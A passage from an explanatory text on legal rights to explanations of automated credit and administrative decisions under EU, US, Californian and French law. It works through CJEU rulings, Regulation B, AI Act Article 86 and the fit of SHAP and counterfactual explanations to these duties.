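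Górski gives examples of technically adequate explanations in which an applicant's age counted against her. Suppose a bank publishes its scorecard, requires 600 points, and deducts 40 from everyone over 50. A woman of 55 with a permanent job and no debts applies for a two-year loan and gets 580 points. The bank sends her the full scorecard. All her details are correct, she can repeat the sum, and an auditor confirms that the bank applies the same rule to everyone. She can see that she would have had 620 points without the deduction, so the bank has fully explained how it reached its decision.

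She still hasn't received a good reason for being refused the loan because of her age. The bank might answer that borrowers over 50 defaulted more often in its records. Perhaps many of them had taken out long loans and then retired, which doesn't apply to her. Even if the pattern holds for people in her position, the bank has to defend judging her by it, and it needs more than statistics to do that. The refusal might be correct by the bank's own standards, so she has to challenge those standards. Whether the law allows the deduction is a separate question.

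The reverse can also happen. If a man's monthly debts are larger than his income, a loan officer can use his file to justify refusing him, even if she can't follow the decision trees that produced his score.

Górski regards justification as a better standard for consumers than technical explanation, and is right that a list of weights is of little use to most of them. But a justification written separately from the calculation may be a rationalisation. A bank could deduct points for the woman's age, then find a more respectable reason in her file and write to her that she was refused for her short credit history. Górski suggests that language models might one day write justifications with the help of expert rules, but warns that they can present false information as fact. A justification would have to defend the facts that changed the outcome, and the bank needs a faithful explanation to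 identify them. The woman could see from the scorecard that the bank has to defend the 40 points it deducted for her age, although the scorecard didn't justify the refusal.

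## What the law requires to be explained

In the European Union, the woman of 55 who lost 40 points for her age could demand an account of how a program had used her data, provided the program had in effect made the decision. In the United States, a lender would have to give her its main reasons for any refusal, even one by a human loan officer, but it could state them in a single line. French law forbids public bodies to let a program decide alone if they can't explain what it did.

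### Data protection law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, deals with automated decisions mainly in two articles. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let her ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

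Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what the processing means for them. It normally has a month to reply. Article 15 also entitles them to a copy of their personal data, whether a person or a machine made the decision, and that copy would reveal a false entry.

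A lender could try to avoid the duty to explain the logic by arguing that its program only advises. SCHUFA made a similar argument after a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the court papers as OQ. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. It gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

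The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank usually couldn't give one because it doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

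The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it. An agency whose scores are decisive therefore needs one of the three exceptions to operate lawfully.

Whether the ruling applies depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score. If a loan officer weighs it against other evidence and often departs from it, Article 22 may not apply. The applicant's claim to information about the logic then becomes doubtful, although Article 15 grants that information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a wider reading. Lenders therefore have the same incentive to stress human involvement that UnitedHealth had with nH Predict.

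### A phone contract for €10 a month

For years it was unclear whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the regulation, but not in Article 15 or 22. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that there was no such right. A dispute over a very small sum later settled the question.

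A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check to her. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that trade secret protection covered everything it hadn't already told her.

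According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told CK little more than her score and that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". The score indicated that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the law, and the ruling became final. But when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided no new information.

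CK sued again, and the Vienna court had to work out what exactly the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who asked for four things:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. The same comparison exposed the bank's account in the case of Anna and Ben. The Vienna court feared that any organisation could supply false information if there were no way of checking it. It referred the questions to the CJEU.

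The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision. This duty applies even when the calculation is complex.

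The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, not just plausible. Applying this to CK's case, the judges said that if the real credit check produced a different result from the one the company had sent her, the company must explain the difference and how it reached the real result.

Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. This protects CK from a page of formulas, but she also can't count on getting the formula even if she would understand it. The law may therefore not entitle her to the expert's second item, and a good summary may be more useful to her.

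The judges suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in the same year that they denied the right existed. The CJEU left the decision to the Vienna court, which "could" find such information transparent and intelligible enough. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU likewise said only that such information could be appropriate.

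An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a **trade secret** or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule because the interests must be weighed in each case.

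The same procedure is the best answer to the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. A judge could inspect other people's scores, which the CJEU did not give CK the right to see, and check whether the company's explanation is consistent with them. CK would have to trust the judge's examination, which is easier than trusting the company.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on the blog *Recent developments in European Consumer Law*, describes the judgment as only a first step and points out that consumers still can't directly obtain the weights that agencies give to their data. *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), by the law firm CMS, stresses the uncertainty for companies. It notes that the judgment doesn't specify how much an authority may ask for or how it must protect the trade secret, and suggests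 that some companies may avoid invoking trade secrecy for that reason. If so, applicants gain, since a company that wants to keep its formula from the authorities has a good reason to write a better explanation.

Few people would pursue a dispute over €10 a month for as long as CK did. The judgment came more than five years after the final Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

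### Pending changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. This would matter for credit agencies because the SCHUFA ruling relies on reading the article as a prohibition.

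National governments seem to have resisted the change. A draft compromise among them had apparently dropped it by March 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several changes to the GDPR but doesn't mention Article 22. This suggests that the governments want to leave that article unchanged, though the summary may be incomplete.

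The European Parliament still has to agree on its position before negotiations can begin, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides adopt a new text, the current Article 22 and the two CJEU rulings still apply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make with a program's help (the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces the current wording). A person may request an explanation if a deployer makes a decision about her based on output from certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the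 decision-making and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure such as electricity and water. The list includes programs that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. It leaves out programs that detect financial fraud, so a cardholder whose payment was blocked by the 250-tree fraud model would have no claim under Article 86.

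EU or national law may also exempt particular uses or restrict the duty, and Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. The article has no rule of its own on trade secrets, and the CJEU's procedure for them concerns the GDPR, so it is not yet clear what a deployer may withhold.

Górski concludes from the last exception that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive already covers it. Article 18(8) of that directive gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also state their view and ask the lender for a review. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

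This is probably the most useful of the European rights for an ordinary consumer loan. It applies even if the program didn't make the decision alone. The lender itself must give the explanation, even if it bought the score from an agency, so it will have to find out how the agency calculated the score if it doesn't know.

Górski's conclusion is sound for loans of this kind but too broad for credit as a whole, because the directive doesn't cover mortgages. If a bank employee refuses a mortgage partly because of a program's score, the applicant may not be able to rely on the GDPR either, since the decision wasn't fully automated. Article 86 gives way to other rules only "to the extent" that they provide the right to an explanation, so the applicant could reasonably argue that it applies here.

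**When the right begins** is hard to determine. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law published in July, had already postponed part of it. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, identifies this part as Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of their providers and deployers. For systems listed in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

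Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Service Desk shows no amendment to it. An applicant can therefore argue that she has had the right since August 2026, because the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists. The bank can answer that the right covers only "high-risk" systems, and that listed systems become high-risk through Article 6, which has been postponed. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, so nobody can reliably tell which systems the right covers without applying Article 6.

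The bank has the better argument, because Article 86 depends on a legal category that doesn't yet apply. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used to decide about them is also postponed, so before December 2027 many people wouldn't know they had anything to ask about. But neither the wording of Article 86 nor the new timetable settles the point, and a court could decide otherwise. CMS reported in March 2025 that a national court had already asked the CJEU to interpret Article 86(1). Until there is an authoritative answer, a refused applicant does better to cite the GDPR and, from November 2026, the national rules on consumer credit.

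### Credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B sets out the details. Refused applicants have a right to the reasons whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so the law avoids the argument about human involvement that causes so much trouble in Europe.

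The lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It can include its reasons in the notice or tell her that she may ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender refused the application automatically because of one fact, such as an earlier bankruptcy, it must name that fact. A bank that refuses someone because she is on its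 blacklist therefore can't give factors from its credit score as the reasons.

However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. Under the commentary, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short". The lender can therefore keep its formula, weights and threshold secret, and it doesn't have to tell her what would have led to an approval. American law has had little need to weigh trade secrets against this right because the required notice reveals so little. If the lender used a credit score from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it.

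The 55-year-old woman would learn from such a notice that her age was a principal reason. She might then find out that the deduction was legal, because Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age as long as age doesn't count against applicants 62 or older.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, has issued two circulars on complex models. Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, states that a lender can't excuse itself from giving reasons by saying that its algorithm is too complicated to identify them. It also warns that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, states that a lender can't just tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the regulation's sample forms.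 For example, if a lender's algorithm rejects an applicant because of his profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful.

It isn't safe to base a lender's policy or an applicant's complaint on either circular. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, and anyone citing either circular as current guidance should first check that list. The basic duty doesn't depend on the circulars, because the Act requires specific reasons, Regulation B requires the principal ones, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. Without the circulars, applicants would lack a clear official statement on post-hoc methods.

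### California's rules on automated decisions

California has added a right that looks more like the European one. Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing, education, health care and lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on them.

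The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules would still apply to a business whose manager approves every recommendation without reading the file. This test is more precise than the word "solely" in the GDPR, but an outsider would still need evidence of what the manager did.

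A business must tell people before it uses the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Afterwards a person can ask what the business used the technology for, how it processed her personal information to produce the output about her, and what part the output played in the decision. The business may withhold trade secrets and information that would help people commit fraud. It doesn't have to submit the secret to a regulator first, so its own judgement about what is secret carries more weight than it would under the GDPR.

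The new right may help rejected loan applicants less than the word "lending" suggests, because the California Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That act governs financial privacy and applies to most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. Rejected job applicants are likely to benefit more, since the right fills a gap for them: the federal duty to give specific reasons applies only to credit.

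### France's limit on self-learning algorithms

The rules so far require somebody to explain a decision. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, instead considered a law that allowed public authorities to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Senators objected that if a program revised its own rules, the authorities would be giving up their power to make the rules.

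The Council upheld the law, but on strict conditions. The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. The Council therefore held that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

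This doesn't ban machine learning. An authority could train a model on old cases, test it, approve it and then keep it fixed until the next review. But the requirement of a detailed explanation applies to the fixed model too. A program that updates itself every night is the clearest case of something a welfare office can't explain, but an office that used several hundred decision trees to refuse benefits would also have difficulty meeting the requirement, even if the trees never changed.

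The Council dealt with secrecy in the same way. If an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not base a decision solely on that algorithm. The judge in the Houston teachers' case reasoned similarly, but in France this is a general condition for fully automated decisions by public bodies. The authority must also state in each decision that it used an algorithm. People can ask for the algorithm's main rules, including the data used and the weights applied to their own situation. They can also appeal to the authority, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it decides the appeal.

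The limit has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to banks or other private companies, and it doesn't stop a public authority from using an unexplainable program to advise an official who makes the final decision. France therefore still has to determine, as other countries do, whether the official really makes that decision.

### One refusal, two notices

Suppose a bank uses the two-fact formula and refuses the applicant who has a steady income and no savings. The program decided alone, and she scored 0.5 when she needed 0.6. Under American law the core of the notice could be very short:

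> We have refused your application for a loan. The principal reason is the amount of your savings.

The bank would have to add its name and address, a standard statement that federal law prohibits discrimination in lending, and the name of the agency that supervises it. Regulation B doesn't require the bank to state the savings threshold, though "Your savings are below 10 thousand" would be more helpful. Without the threshold, an applicant with 9 thousand in savings wouldn't learn that she was only 1 thousand short.

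A European bank answering a request under Article 15(1)(h) would have to write more:

> A computer program decided on your application without human involvement. It used two facts about you: you have a steady income, and we have recorded no savings. It combined them into a score, in which savings count for more if income is steady. Your score was too low for a loan. With the same income and savings of at least 10,000, you would have reached the required score. We used the score only to decide on this loan. You can tell us your view, contest the decision and ask one of our employees to review it.

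This draft letter names the data, describes the procedure and shows how a change in the data would affect the result. It leaves out the formula, which the CJEU considers neither necessary nor sufficient. It also shows her that the bank recorded no savings, so she would notice the omission if she had 12 thousand in another account. The letter would cover much of what the Consumer Credit Directive requires to be explained, though the bank would also have to explain the risks of automated processing. If Article 86 applied, the letter would already cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

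Whether a bank could replace these sentences with the output of a standard explanation method is less certain. The likely answers are:

| Duty | A list of SHAP values alone | A counterfactual alone |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Probably not enough | Possibly enough, if she also learns which data the bank used |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not enough, because it leaves out the system's role | Not enough, for the same reason |
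| Regulation B | Usable for choosing the reasons, if the ranking is accurate | Risky, because it may omit a principal reason |

**SHAP fits the American rule** better than the European one. The commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways of finding the principal reasons from a scorecard. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. If each factor has its own points, SHAP calculates exactly these differences when the same group is used for comparison.

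The two-fact formula doesn't give each factor its own points, because savings are worth more to someone with a steady income. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce "substantially similar" results, but a model without separate points for each factor has no official result to compare them with. A lender can still defend SHAP in the easy cases. Our applicant's savings have a negative SHAP value whether the bank compares her with everyone or only with the approved profile, so both comparisons produce the same notice. In a model with hundreds of interacting trees, the ranking of factors may change with the comparison group, and it is unclear under Regulation B which ranking is right.

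If the bank gave her the list "income +0.20, savings −0.20" under the GDPR, she would learn which facts it used. But she couldn't reliably work out from the list how a change in her savings would affect the result. The floor model and the window model treat savings differently, yet both would produce this list. If two banks apply different rules but send the same two numbers, they can hardly both have explained the procedure "actually applied".

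**A counterfactual** comes closer to what the CJEU suggested. Its weakness is that a bank can often choose from many, as Bordt and colleagues showed. The CJEU hasn't ruled on whether giving one true counterfactual is then enough. An applicant has a good argument for more, because "procedure and principles" in the court's general formula refers to how the bank reached its decision, while a counterfactual describes one change that would have led to a different result.

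Programs that search for counterfactuals are often limited to facts that people can change. That is sensible for advice but risky for the American notice, because Regulation B requires the principal reasons even if they are unchangeable. If a bank told the woman of 55 to pay off a credit card but didn't mention the 40 points for her age, the notice would be unlawful even though the advice was useful.

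The two methods also differ for an applicant who has neither savings nor a steady income and scores 0.2. With the four profiles as the comparison group, SHAP gives −0.20 for income and −0.10 for savings, so an American notice should list both. He might still think that fixing the first would be enough. A counterfactual would show that he needs both a steady income and savings of 10 thousand, but Regulation B doesn't require the bank to tell him this.

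Neither legal system has fully settled what happens when the lender can't give a faithful explanation. The CJEU held that a model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain its decisions, and Circular 2022-03 takes the same position for American lenders. Applied strictly, this means that a bank with an unexplainable model breaks the law each time it owes someone an explanation, and would have to replace the model to comply. Only the French decision states this consequence explicitly, and only for public bodies. In practice, a bank can keep using the model and send letters based on an approximation of it until an applicant, a regulator or a court asks how accurate the approximation is.
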